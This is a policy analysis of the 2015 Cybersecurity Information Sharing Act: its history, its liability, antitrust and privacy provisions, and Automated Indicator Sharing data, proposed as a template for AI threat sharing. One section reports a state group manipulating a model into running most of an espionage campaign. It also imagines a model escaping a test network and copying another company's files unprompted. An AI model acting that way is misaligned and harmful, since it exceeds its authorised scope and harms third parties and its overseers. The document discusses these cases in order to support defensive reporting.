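# The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a Template for Sharing AI Threat Information

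## Why companies hesitate to share threat information, and how Congress responded

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) is a United States law that lets companies voluntarily exchange technical information about cyber threats with one another and with the government, and shields them from some of the legal risks of doing so. Congress passed the Act in December 2015, and it lapsed in 2025 and again in 2026. By then, the companies that train advanced AI models had a similar problem, because they learn things about attackers and about their own models that their competitors also need to know. A 2026 bill borrows the Act's definitions for these companies. How well the Act can serve as a template depends a good deal on why companies withheld information before it passed, because a statute can remove some of those reasons but do little about others.

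Suppose a retailer's security team finds an intruder on its network. The team learns that the intruder used a contractor's stolen password, which internet addresses the malicious software connected to, and how it reached the payment system. A rival chain could block the same attack that afternoon if it had those details. A similar case occurred in 2013 and 2014, when attackers got into Target by impersonating a contractor and Home Depot was then breached in a similar attack through a vendor. The broad outline of the Target attack was already public, according to *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015), an economic analysis by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress. But the details of breaches in those years mostly came from outside experts and rarely from the companies themselves.

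Companies did have places to share such details. A presidential directive of 1998 called for information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which are private non-profit bodies, usually one per industry, that collect threat reports from their members, analyse them and send out warnings. Some let members report anonymously. But members don't have to report threats, and centres don't have to tell the government about them. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that in May 2000 a financial industry sharing body learned of the ILOVEYOU computer worm hours before the government did and did not directly alert the agencies concerned. CNAS presents the episode as a harm caused by legal deterrents to sharing, but its account does not show that legal worries held the body back.

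### The legal fears

The retailer's lawyers could give several reasons not to share threat information. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, a legal analysis from March 2015, judged some of these reasons more theoretical than actual.

The law on private communications is the most technical of them. To find out how an intruder works, a security team often has to read what passes over the network, including the text of emails. The Wiretap Act makes it a crime, and grounds for a civil suit, to intercept the contents of an electronic communication in transit or to disclose illegally intercepted contents. One exception allows interception if a party to the communication consents. Consent generally requires notice, however, and a company hunting for intruders wants to hide its monitoring. Eight states generally required both parties to consent, so an attacker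 could in effect block the monitoring by refusing. Another exception lets a provider of communication services intercept and disclose contents to protect its own rights or property. Several courts and the Justice Department read "its own" strictly. On that reading, a company may monitor its network to protect itself, but it is doubtful whether it may pass the contents of messages to a rival for the rival's protection.

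The Stored Communications Act covers stored messages, and its ban on disclosure applies only to companies that offer communication or storage services to the public. The ban therefore applies to a public email provider, but probably not to a retailer that forwards the text of a malicious email sent to its own staff. The provider may tell another company which internet address an attack came from, since an address is not content, but it needs an exception to pass on the message. If the recipient is the government, the statute also restricts sharing records about customers, and lawyers disagreed over whether an attacker's address counted as such a record. The Justice Department published a paper that read the statute narrowly, allowing companies to freely describe a virus to the government. When the 2015 Act lapsed, the law firm Mayer Brown still suggested that paper to companies as a reference,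 in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025).

Customers might also sue for negligence after a breach. To win, a customer has to show that the company owed a duty of care and failed in it, and that the failure caused a real injury. The result depends largely on whether the company could have foreseen the attack. A retailer that describes an intruder's method to an ISAC creates a dated record of what it knew. A rival that receives the warning, does nothing and then suffers the same attack can no longer claim that it was unforeseeable. Negligence law therefore gives companies some reason to avoid both sending and receiving warnings. Shareholders could use the same record against directors, as Target's shareholders might have done when they sued over the 2013 breach. The Congressional Research Service thought the added risk of a negligence suit was fairly small, because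 courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses and had been slow to find that a company should have anticipated a particular attack.

Antitrust law is another reason companies hesitate to share. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, such as price fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's legitimate purpose against its harm to competition. Exchanges between competitors draw scrutiny because rivals who know each other's prices, costs or planned output can coordinate without agreeing to. A sharing group could also shut out a competitor. The technical signature of malware has little to do with prices, and the federal antitrust authorities said roughly that in a 2014 policy statement. But the statement could not stop private plaintiffs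 from suing, and they can recover three times their losses. No court had directly decided how antitrust law applies to companies that cooperate against cyber threats.

Companies had further worries about sharing information with the government. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the public request agency records, so a rival or a journalist might ask for the retailer's report. An earlier statute exempted voluntary submissions, but only if they concerned "critical infrastructure", meaning systems whose loss would debilitate the country, and only if the company followed a separate filing procedure. FOIA's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information might have covered the rest.

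Companies also risk losing legal protections when they share information. A trade secret is protected only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so disclosing it voluntarily can end that protection. Similarly, a company that gives an outsider its lawyers' analysis of a breach generally loses legal privilege, the right to withhold that analysis in court. Companies that wanted threat data from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to sign an agreement, and a former DHS official said its intellectual property terms caused some of them "a lot of heartburn".

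Fear of regulators was perhaps the strongest deterrent. If a company reports a breach to one agency, another may open an investigation or use the report as evidence. The usual example is LabMD, a medical laboratory in Georgia. In 2010 a security company told the government that billing information for nearly 9,000 LabMD patients was accessible on a file-sharing network, and the Federal Trade Commission used the tip to start an investigation. The example is imperfect because LabMD had not volunteered anything, but it does show that shared threat information can be used in enforcement.

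The law before 2015 did not forbid most sharing, but it left companies unsure, and a company could avoid the legal question by not sharing. In a survey of more than 700 security practitioners cited by the Congressional Research Service, half gave potential liability as the main reason for not joining a sharing scheme. In another survey finding, more than a quarter of IT professionals named anti-competitive concerns. These are security staff's views of their employers' motives. They are better evidence of worry than of legal risk, though a clear statute can relieve that worry.

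### Reasons that have little to do with law

Even without legal risk, the retailer may keep quiet. Its security team worked for what it learned, and the company that would gain most from that knowledge is a competitor, because it runs similar systems and sells similar goods. News of a breach may also frighten shoppers and investors, and managers may act on that fear even though the evidence for it is mixed. The Congressional Research Service cites academic work in which breaches depress share prices, but Target's shares rose 19% in the three months after its breach became public, more than those of three competitors.

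Cost matters too, mainly to small companies. The financial industry's ISAC offered membership tiers ranging from free, with limited benefits, to $49,950 a year. In New York State, 60% of large banking organisations belonged to it, compared with 25% of small ones. ISACs also have trouble with free-riding, because they usually cannot stop a member from taking in everyone else's reports and contributing none. Members who give a lot and get little back may conclude that they are mostly helping competitors. The food industry's ISAC closed because too few companies shared anything. The information technology ISAC had 33 members in 2015, not including Google, Apple or Facebook.

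Distrust of the government added to companies' reluctance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much of technology companies' customer data the government could access, and the companies reportedly lost business as a result. Executives also complained that agencies took in information but shared little in return, especially when the agencies' information was classified.

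### From the first House bill to the spending law

Congress tried to remove the legal obstacles with the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a House bill from the 2011–2012 Congress that would have allowed companies to share threat information with each other and with federal agencies. It passed the House by 248 to 168 on 26 April 2012 and died in a Senate committee, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *Votes*. The White House budget office had objected on civil liberties grounds, and critics complained that internet companies could tell agencies, including the tax authority, what their customers did online, as Fox News reported in *House passes cybersecurity bill despite veto threat over privacy*. A broader Senate bill failed two procedural votes that year. The House passed an amended version of its bill in the next Congress, and the Senate again took no action.

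In February 2015 President Obama issued an executive order to promote information sharing and analysis organisations, a looser category than ISACs that includes formal and informal groups from any part of the economy, and directed the DHS cyber centre to coordinate with them. An executive order cannot amend the Wiretap Act or block a private antitrust suit, so this one left companies' legal fears for Congress to address. Two months later the House passed two sharing bills on consecutive days, by 307 to 116 and 355 to 63, as Fischer (2015) records in *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, a comparison of the House and Senate bills.

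The bill moved more slowly in the Senate, where Ron Wyden of Oregon led the opposition, arguing that companies would send the government their customers' personal data along with the technical details. According to the Congressional Record, a speaker in the October debate warned that without strong privacy protections millions of Americans would say, "That is not a cyber security bill; it is a surveillance bill." The sponsors, Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, replied in effect that the hackers were the threat to privacy. Their committee's announcement, *Senate Passes Landmark Cybersecurity Bill* (2015), presented the bill as a way to protect personal data by stopping attacks.

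The Senate passed the bill on 27 October 2015 by 74 to 21. The U.S. Senate's *Today's Senate Floor Activity* (2015) lists the amendments on which the privacy dispute came to a vote that day, along with one on the bill's duration:

| Sponsor | Purpose of the amendment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Stricter removal of personal information before sharing | Failed, 41–55 |
| Heller | Protection for information reasonably believed to be personal | Failed, 47–49 |
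| Coons | DHS review of every report to remove certain personal information | Failed, 41–54 |
| Franken | Revised definitions of a threat and of the information to share | Failed, 35–60 |
| Leahy | No exemption from FOIA | Failed, 37–59 |
| Flake | Expiry of the law after ten years | Passed by voice vote |

The Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America opposed the bill, as did other civil society groups, security experts and technology companies. It complained in *Senate Passes Dangerous Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2015) that several amendments had failed by narrow margins, a fair description of Heller's amendment but a stretch for Franken's. Flake's amendment drew the least argument but had the largest later consequences, because its ten-year limit is why the law could lapse in 2025.

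Negotiators from five committees then merged the House and Senate texts. The merged bill made DHS the main entry point for reports to the government and required companies to remove extraneous personal information before sharing and DHS to check again afterwards, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. Congressional leaders put it into a $1.1 trillion spending bill. On 18 December 2015 the House approved the package by 316 to 113 (Congressional Record, 2015), and the Senate followed by 65 to 33 (Congressional Record, *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2016*, 2015). Wyden voted no. These votes are a poor measure of support for the sharing law, because a vote against it was also a vote against funding the government; the October vote is a better measure. Less than a month later a bipartisan group introduced a repeal bill, whose supporters objected to the law's hurried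 passage and its threat to privacy, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016).

Debate before the Act passed was mostly about privacy and legal risk, and much less about companies' commercial reasons for not sharing information. Even with full legal protection, a company has no particular reason to help a competitor. The Congressional Research Service found in June 2015 that the bills did not address competitive incentives at all, apart from writing existing antitrust policy into law. In November, Fischer cautioned that the bills might not substantially reduce companies' resistance to sharing.

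### Two kinds of AI report

The 2015 Act does not specifically address AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes. An AI developer (a company that trains advanced general-purpose models) may hold two quite different kinds of information that others need.

A misuse report covers the accounts, methods and request patterns of people who use a model to do harm. According to CNAS, the developer Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign, with humans only supervising. A misuse report on that campaign would tell other developers which accounts the group had used and how it had worded its requests. Anthropic's position would be close to the retailer's, because the attacker is an outsider and a competitor that hears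 about the method can look for it on its own service. The report may also contain customers' messages, which would raise the same questions about communications law.

A model behaviour report concerns a model that itself acts dangerously or without authorisation. For example, a developer might give its model a task inside a closed test network and discover that the model got out and copied files from another company's server without being told to. Other developers would want to know how the model got out, and the other company would want to know that its files were copied. The developer would be reporting a fault in its own product, so it would fear lawsuits and regulators more than a retailer reporting someone else's attack would. A useful report might also reveal how the developer trains and tests its models, which is among the things it least wants competitors to learn. Some incidents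 call for both kinds of report, such as when a criminal uses a model to attack one target and the model breaks into others that the criminal never mentioned.

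## What the 2015 Act protects and on what conditions

The 2015 Act protects companies only when they share certain kinds of cyber threat information for a certain purpose and first remove some personal details. A few of the protections also depend on who receives the information. A company that misses one of these conditions does not violate the Act, which contains no penalties for sharing. Its sharing is instead subject to the law as it stood before 2015, which was uncertain enough to make company lawyers cautious.

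The Act is in sections 1501 to 1510 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, though Congress moved several of its definitions to section 650 in December 2022. The most detailed official reading is the *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Justice (DOJ). The guidance has no legal force, so a court could read the statute differently.

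### The definitions

The Act defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information on it. This covers data theft, tampering and attacks that knock a website offline. It excludes anything the First Amendment protects, as well as authorised activity with bad side effects, such as a customer using so much bandwidth that the service slows down for others.

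The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that "solely" breaches consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. Someone who installs a home-use program on an office computer, for example, may break the licence without threatening anybody's system. DHS and DOJ point out that many terms of service also ban hacking, and that hacking still counts as a threat when it breaches those terms. The exclusion matters for AI developers because their terms ban many kinds of misuse.

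A "security vulnerability" is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A "security control" is a technical or managerial safeguard that protects a system and its information against unauthorised attempts to harm them. The definition of a vulnerability does not require an attacker or any damage, so a software publisher that finds a hole in its own product can share the discovery under the Act before anyone has exploited it.

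Most of what companies share is a "cyber threat indicator", meaning information that is necessary to describe or identify one of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as odd traffic that appears to probe a network for weaknesses
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself, including unusual activity that suggests one exists
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
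- malicious command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs machines that are already compromised
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of the stolen information
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law prohibits its disclosure
- any combination of these

The word "necessary" limits the list. A company that hands over the entire hard drive of a hacked computer will probably include a lot that describes no threat, and DHS and DOJ warn that the Act may not cover the transfer. The company can instead share only the malware and the addresses the malware contacted. The same caution applies to bulk network logs. Background information can qualify if the recipient needs it to understand the threat. For instance, a company that reports strange logins may include examples of the same user's normal logins for comparison.

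Despite its apparent breadth, the seventh category is weaker than the others because of its proviso. For the first six categories, the Act overrides laws that would forbid disclosure. Under the seventh, an attribute of a threat does not qualify as an indicator if a law forbids disclosing it, so the Act does not protect its disclosure. A company would therefore be safer fitting its report into one of the first six.

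A "defensive measure" is an action, device, signature, technique or similar step that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. It can be as simple as a firewall rule that blocks one kind of traffic. The definition excludes any measure that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to another party's system without the owner's consent. Congress wanted to rule out "hacking back", in which a victim breaks into the attacker's machines to retrieve or delete stolen files. The House Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* states this intent, and it has the same standing as a conference committee's explanation of a bill.

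Finally, a company must act for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability. Whether sharing a fact qualifies can depend on who shares it and why. If attackers plant malicious code in a supplier's software, a researcher who names the supplier to its customers so that they can check their networks has a cybersecurity purpose, but a competitor who names the supplier to sell its own product does not. DHS and DOJ add that publishing a victim's name widely is less likely to qualify than telling the people who can act on it.

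### Permission to monitor and share

Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a private company may monitor its own systems and run defensive measures on them for cybersecurity purposes. It may do the same on another organisation's systems with that organisation's written consent. Any "non-federal entity" may share indicators and defensive measures with, or receive them from, any other non-federal entity or the federal government. The term covers companies, ISACs, and state and local governments. It excludes foreign powers and companies that are arms of them, but other foreign companies can take part.

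All of these permissions apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which DHS and DOJ read as overriding any conflicting federal civil or criminal law. That reading removes the main difficulty with the Wiretap Act, because a company may now share the contents of messages with a rival to protect the rival, as long as the contents are part of an indicator.

The Act also preempts state and local laws that restrict or expressly regulate the activities it authorises. DHS and DOJ cite state data privacy laws as an example. By the same logic, the Act should override state laws that require both parties to a communication to consent to monitoring, so an attacker could no longer block monitoring by withholding consent.

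In return, senders and recipients must both guard indicators with a security control, so that the information doesn't leak to the people it describes. Before sharing, the sender must remove certain personal information. The recipient must obey any lawful restriction the sender places on the information, such as a rule that only an ISAC's members may see it. DHS and DOJ treat every transmission as a separate act of sharing, so an ISAC that forwards a member's report has to meet these conditions itself.

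The Act let companies continue the information sharing they lawfully did before 2015, and a company may still share information outside the Act's definitions if other law allows it.

### Protection from lawsuits

Permission to share gives a company a good defence if someone sues, but the company may still spend months in court before it can use that defence. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) therefore bars anyone from bringing or maintaining a lawsuit against a private entity for monitoring a system, or for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure, if the entity followed the Act. A court must promptly dismiss any such suit. To be protected when sharing with the federal government, a company must also use DHS's channel or one of two exceptions to it.

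Congress deliberately included no matching clause for companies that operate defensive measures. Monitoring and sharing mostly move information, but a defensive measure changes how a system behaves and can affect people outside the company. A faulty blocking rule might cut off a hospital that shares an internet address with an attacker. The hospital would have little recourse if a court had to dismiss its claim at once. Under the Act, the hospital can sue and the company can reply that the Act authorised its measure. The court would then have to decide whether the measure substantially harmed the hospital's systems, because the Act's definition of "defensive measure" excludes measures that do. The Congressional Research Service lists "implementing protective actions" among the activities with liability protection, but the liability section contains no such clause.

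The protection also covers only suits about the monitoring or sharing itself. Customers can still sue a company over poor security that let an intruder steal their data, and the Act does not expressly keep a shared indicator out of evidence in that suit. An older DHS programme for critical infrastructure information bars the direct use of a submission in a civil action without the submitter's consent. DHS and DOJ note this difference and say that a company may use both schemes at once if it meets the requirements of each.

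Another clause offers some reassurance to companies that receive warnings. The Act creates no duty to share an indicator, or to warn anyone or act after receiving one, so a retailer that ignores an alert has not violated the Act. But the clause does not rule out duties under other laws. A customer suing for negligence under state law might still cite the ignored alert, so the lawyers' worry about creating a dated record remains partly justified.

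Because the Act imposes no duty to share, it also does not solve the free-rider problem. Sharing stays voluntary because an agency may not make its warnings conditional on a company sending some back, and because sharing with one organisation gives no one a right to similar information.

Some senators wanted to narrow the liability protection. Senator Rand Paul's amendment would have denied immunity to companies that broke a user or privacy agreement with their customers. A business coalition opposed it in a position paper from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, arguing that companies would stay out of sharing schemes if they expected "frivolous lawsuits" over monitoring and sharing. The final Act does not contain the exception, but it leaves existing contracts and terms of service in place. It is not obvious what a court should do if a bank promises never to disclose a customer's data and then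 discloses some of it in a valid indicator.

### The antitrust exemption

The antitrust exemption covers two or more private entities that exchange indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. It also covers "assistance" in preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat. In that respect it is wider than the liability protection, which covers only monitoring and the sharing of indicators and defensive measures. If one bank lends another its malware analysts, the antitrust exemption can apply to the analysts' help as well as to any technical details the banks share.

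DHS and DOJ read the Act's antitrust exemption as covering federal antitrust law and state laws modelled on it. The exemption also binds private plaintiffs, unlike the antitrust authorities' 2014 policy statement.

Congress listed conduct that the Act never permits, even between companies that are also fighting a real attack:

- fixing prices
- dividing a market between competitors
- monopolising a market or trying to
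- boycotting
- exchanging price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition

The list is easy to follow when companies share a malicious internet address, but harder when they want to coordinate what they do next. Two banks may tell each other that a supplier's software has a dangerous flaw. If they then agree not to buy from the supplier until it lowers its prices, their agreement goes well beyond security and is a boycott. An agreement to stop using the software until the supplier fixes the flaw falls somewhere in between, and the text does not make clear whether it is allowed.

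### Protections for reports to the government

Several protections exist only because the recipient is a government body, and they respond fairly directly to the fears that companies had before 2015.

The first protection exempts indicators and defensive measures that a company shares with the federal government under the Act from FOIA and from state and local open-records laws. The company does not have to show that the information concerns critical infrastructure, as the earlier statute required. A state or local body that holds shared information has a similar exemption, although DHS and DOJ leave it to that body to invoke the exemption when someone requests the information.

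Sharing information with the federal government also does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. DHS and DOJ read this to include attorney-client privilege. A company can designate what it sends as commercial, financial and proprietary information, and the government must then treat it that way. But the waiver rule covers only disclosure to the federal government. If a company shares a trade secret with a rival, its protection depends on restricting the rival's use and on a court agreeing that those restrictions were reasonable steps to keep the secret.

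A smaller protection covers companies with business before an agency. Rules on "ex parte" contact limit or require disclosure of private communications with officials who are deciding a case or writing a regulation. These rules do not apply to sharing under the Act, so a bank can warn an agency about an attack while the agency is drafting a rule for banks.

The limit on regulators is the most important of these protections, given how much companies feared enforcement. No federal, state, tribal or local government may use shared indicators or defensive measures to regulate the "lawful" activity of any non-federal entity, including through enforcement actions. This protects both the company that sent an indicator and any company the indicator describes. The bar also covers what companies do to comply with mandatory standards. A regulator with specific authority over cybersecurity may use the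 information to inform new rules for information systems, which Congress's drafters described as a narrow exception.

It is debatable how much this would have helped LabMD, the laboratory that the Federal Trade Commission investigated after a tip. DHS and DOJ read the Act as generally barring agencies from using shared indicators in enforcement actions. But the Act protects only lawful activity, and an agency that brings such an action nearly always claims that the company broke the law, so a regulator might argue that careless security is not protected. The bar also applies to the shared information itself, so it might not stop a regulator who learned the same facts from a newspaper.

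A company that sends an indicator to DHS under the Act must still meet its other reporting duties, such as notifying a regulator of a breach. The machine-readable format of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the DHS exchange system, has no room for the details that regulators normally ask for.

### Personal information and the privacy dispute

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information it knows is about or identifies a specific person, unless that information is directly related to the threat. It can have an employee review each indicator or use software configured to remove such information. A company that knowingly leaves the information in loses all of the Act's protections for that disclosure.

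Under this test, a company sharing a phishing email can include the sender's address, the subject line, the malicious link and the attached file, even though they may identify a particular person, because other companies need them to spot the same email. It normally has to remove the names of the employees who received the email. An employee's address can stay, however, if an attacker has taken over that person's account at a large company and is sending malicious emails from it. Outsiders need the exact address to block those emails, since blocking every message from the company would stop far too much ordinary mail. If the attacker is targeting senior managers, the phrase "senior managers" is usually enough without their names.

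DHS and DOJ list kinds of information that are unlikely to be directly related to a threat, including medical records, personnel files, shopping and credit histories, school records, bank statements and data about children under 13. The statute does not expressly extend the removal duty to defensive measures, but DHS and DOJ encourage companies to review them anyway, since a defensive measure can contain an indicator.

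The duty to filter out personal information favours companies in two ways. First, it covers only what the sender knows to be personal at the time of sharing, so a company that doesn't realise a string of characters identifies somebody can leave it in. Heller's failed amendment would have replaced knowledge with reasonable belief. Second, the duty applies only to information a company shares. A company hunting for intruders may read a great deal of personal correspondence on its own network, as long as it has a cybersecurity purpose, and need only filter what it sends out.

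Federal agencies also have to tell recipients if they passed on something to them in error, once they learn of the mistake, and to notify any United States person whose personal information was shared in violation of the Act. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must review the government's privacy guidelines at least every two years. The review by DHS and DOJ (2020) produced only minor changes.

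The Act limits how agencies may use the information they receive. They may use it for cybersecurity, including to identify the source of a threat. They may also use it to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, or to a serious threat to a child. And they may use it to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from those specific threats of death, injury or economic harm, as well as identity theft, computer fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets. State and local governments may use what they receive for the same purposes.

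Privacy groups thought the list was far too long. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington, found the provision on government use overly permissive. The crimes at the end of the list show why. A company may send DHS an email to help stop a piece of malware, and prosecutors may later use that email against somebody for leaking secrets, which has no connection to protecting the company's network. Prosecutors would normally have needed a warrant or other legal process to get the same message from an email provider. Critics also objected that the knowledge standard rewards a company for not looking very hard.

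The bill's supporters replied that the privacy protections were already substantial. The definition of an indicator excludes most personal data, and the company must filter what is left. In a paper published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a coalition said that the drafters had worked diligently to meet the concerns of privacy and civil liberties organisations. Another argument was that companies needed certainty. If a company could lose its immunity because a judge later decided that it should have recognised a name, its lawyers might again advise it to share nothing.

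According to the Congressional Research Service, recent reviews by inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, have not found that anyone shared personally identifiable information in violation of the Act. This is good evidence against the prediction that companies would use the Act to send the government large amounts of customer data, but weaker evidence on the critics' main points. The reviews looked for violations, and a company that unknowingly sends personal information, or a prosecutor who uses an indicator in an espionage case, does not violate the Act. The Automated Indicator Sharing system also mostly carries indicators from government agencies, so the reviews may not have had much company data to examine.

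### One indicator sent to four recipients

Suppose a bank discovers that several employees have received an email with a malicious attachment. Opening the attachment installs a program that connects to a server at a particular internet address. The bank's security team prepares an indicator with the sender's address, the subject line, a digital fingerprint of the attachment and the server's address. It deletes the employees' names. The bank then sends the indicator, which it has not shared before, to a rival bank and the financial industry's ISAC. It also sends the indicator through AIS to CISA, the DHS cyber defence agency, and emails it to an FBI agent.

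The statute required guidance only on sharing with the federal government. DHS and DOJ added an annex on sharing between private entities after CDT and some companies asked for it. Together, the main guidance and the annex give these results for the bank's four messages.

| Protection | Rival bank | ISAC | CISA through AIS | FBI agent by email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that overrides conflicting federal and state law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
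| Prompt dismissal of lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless it follows up an indicator that the bank already sent to DHS or its regulator |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes | Yes | Covers only exchanges between private entities | Covers only exchanges between private entities |
| Exemption from FOIA and similar state laws | Only once the government receives it | Only once the government receives it | Yes | Yes |
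| No waiver of privilege or trade secret protection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment as proprietary information, if the bank asks | No, but the bank can restrict its use | No, but the bank can restrict its use | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on use by regulators | Only once the government receives it | Only once the government receives it | Yes | Yes |
| Waiver of rules on ex parte contact | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes | Yes |

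The Act treats the rival and the ISAC the same way because both are private entities. The bank may attach a condition, such as not revealing which bank was the target, and the rival must honour it. If the ISAC later passes the indicator to DHS, the government protections apply from then on. If the ISAC adds customers' names it knows are irrelevant, only the ISAC loses its liability protection. The bank would keep its protection even if the ISAC never told the government anything.

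AIS gives the bank nearly all the protections in the table. The bank must first sign terms of use and connect a server, but a company that wants to avoid this can email CISA or fill in a web form and receive the same statutory protections. AIS does not reveal the bank's identity to other participants unless the bank agrees. The antitrust gap in the table matters less than it appears to, because a bank that reports to an agency is not making a deal with a competitor. DHS and DOJ mention the antitrust exemption in their general discussion of sharing with federal agencies but omit it from their tables of protections for those routes. The statutory text of the exemption refers to private entities.

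The bank is permitted to send the email to the FBI, and most of the protections for government reports apply, but the bank gets no liability protection for it. The Act gives that protection for sharing with the government only through the DHS channel or under two exceptions. The first covers follow-up communications in which a company describes the threat behind an indicator it has already shared, or helps to develop a defence. The second lets a regulated company communicate with its own federal regulator about a threat. An unprompted email to an FBI agent fits neither exception, and it doesn't count as sharing through the DHS channel even if the agent forwards it to DHS a minute later.

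The bank can fix this by sending the indicator to CISA first and then writing to the FBI agent about it, because the second message can then qualify as a follow-up. It could also start with its federal banking regulator, since a first report to that regulator carries liability protection and a first report to the FBI does not. This difference is a little strange, given that companies feared regulators more than almost anyone.

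Senator Tom Cotton proposed an amendment to exempt some communications from the DHS channel. It was pending when the Senate resumed debate on 27 October, according to the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015). The index to the debates also lists a proposal to protect businesses that share threats with the FBI or the Secret Service. The final Act contains no general exception of this kind. DHS and DOJ play down the consequences, saying that companies do not generally face liability for reporting a crime to law enforcement. That is probably true of the bank's short email about a malicious server. A company with a longer and more sensitive report would have better reason to contact CISA first.

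## Automated Indicator Sharing and the dispute over how much the Act was used

Most sharing under the 2015 Act happens out of public view. If the bank emails its indicator to a rival, no official counts the message. AIS is an exception, because the Act required inspectors general to tell Congress every two years how many indicators and defensive measures passed through it. Both sides in the debate over renewing the Act rely on those figures. But the figures cover only one government system, and the Act also protects a great deal of sharing that happens outside it.

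### How an indicator travels through AIS

DHS built AIS in 2016, and CISA has run it since Congress created the agency in 2018. Joining is free and voluntary. Participants include companies, ISACs, federal agencies, state and local governments, and some foreign governments and companies. The system costs about $1 million a month to run, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG).

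If the bank sends its indicator of the phishing email this way, its software first writes the indicator in STIX, a standard language for describing threats. The receiving machine can then tell a server address from a file fingerprint without human help. The software sends the message to CISA using a companion standard called TAXII. The bank can add a confidence rating and a label that limits how widely recipients may share the indicator.

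CISA's system then scans the submission for personal information. It sends anything doubtful to an analyst (DHS OIG, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2022) and passes the rest through automatically. In the bank's case, the analyst would probably keep the sender's address and delete any employee's name the bank had missed.

CISA also attaches an "opinion score", which reflects whether CISA can corroborate the indicator from other sources. A recipient might set its firewall to block anything with a high score and send the rest to its analysts. CISA introduced the score with a new version of AIS in March 2022, partly to reduce false alarms.

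The indicator then goes out to participants through one or more of three collections. Every participant can use the public collection. The federal collection is for agencies that have signed a joint agreement, and a third, much smaller collection is for non-federal participants that have signed a closer collaboration agreement with CISA. Other organisations get the data indirectly, through an ISAC or a commercial security product. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reported in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that CISA had agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to help agencies that struggled to connect directly.

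The government also contributes indicators. CISA analysts take some from classified reports and remove the secret parts before releasing them. The background can stay classified, so a recipient may learn that an address is dangerous without learning why.

### Sharp rises and falls

The 2025 review by DHS OIG gives the number of participants from 2016 and the number of indicators and defensive measures from 2017.

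| Year | Federal participants | Non-federal participants | All participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
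| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

Participation in AIS grew for four years, then fell by half the next year. According to The Record, DHS OIG's 2024 review attributed the decline partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that contribute data. The loss of two AIS contractor positions in August 2021, when their funding ran out, may have made this worse.

The number of indicators fell by only 18% in 2021, when participation halved, but by 92% the next year. The 92% drop was mainly because one federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns. The federal collection shrank by 99%. The same agency may also account for the jump in 2020, which CISA credited to its outreach. The whole increase that year was about 7.5 million indicators, less than the agency later withdrew.

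Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one private company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year. It contributed 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the platform very probably sent the same ones to both. The annual total adds the two collections together, so it seems to count these indicators twice. The 2024 total was almost ten times as large as the 2023 total, but without the platform it would have been about 1.5 million, roughly 40% more than in 2023.

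However, the platform counts as one participant but passes on data from its own customers, so the participant figures may understate how many organisations contribute. The figures also leave out organisations that receive AIS data through an ISAC or a vendor.

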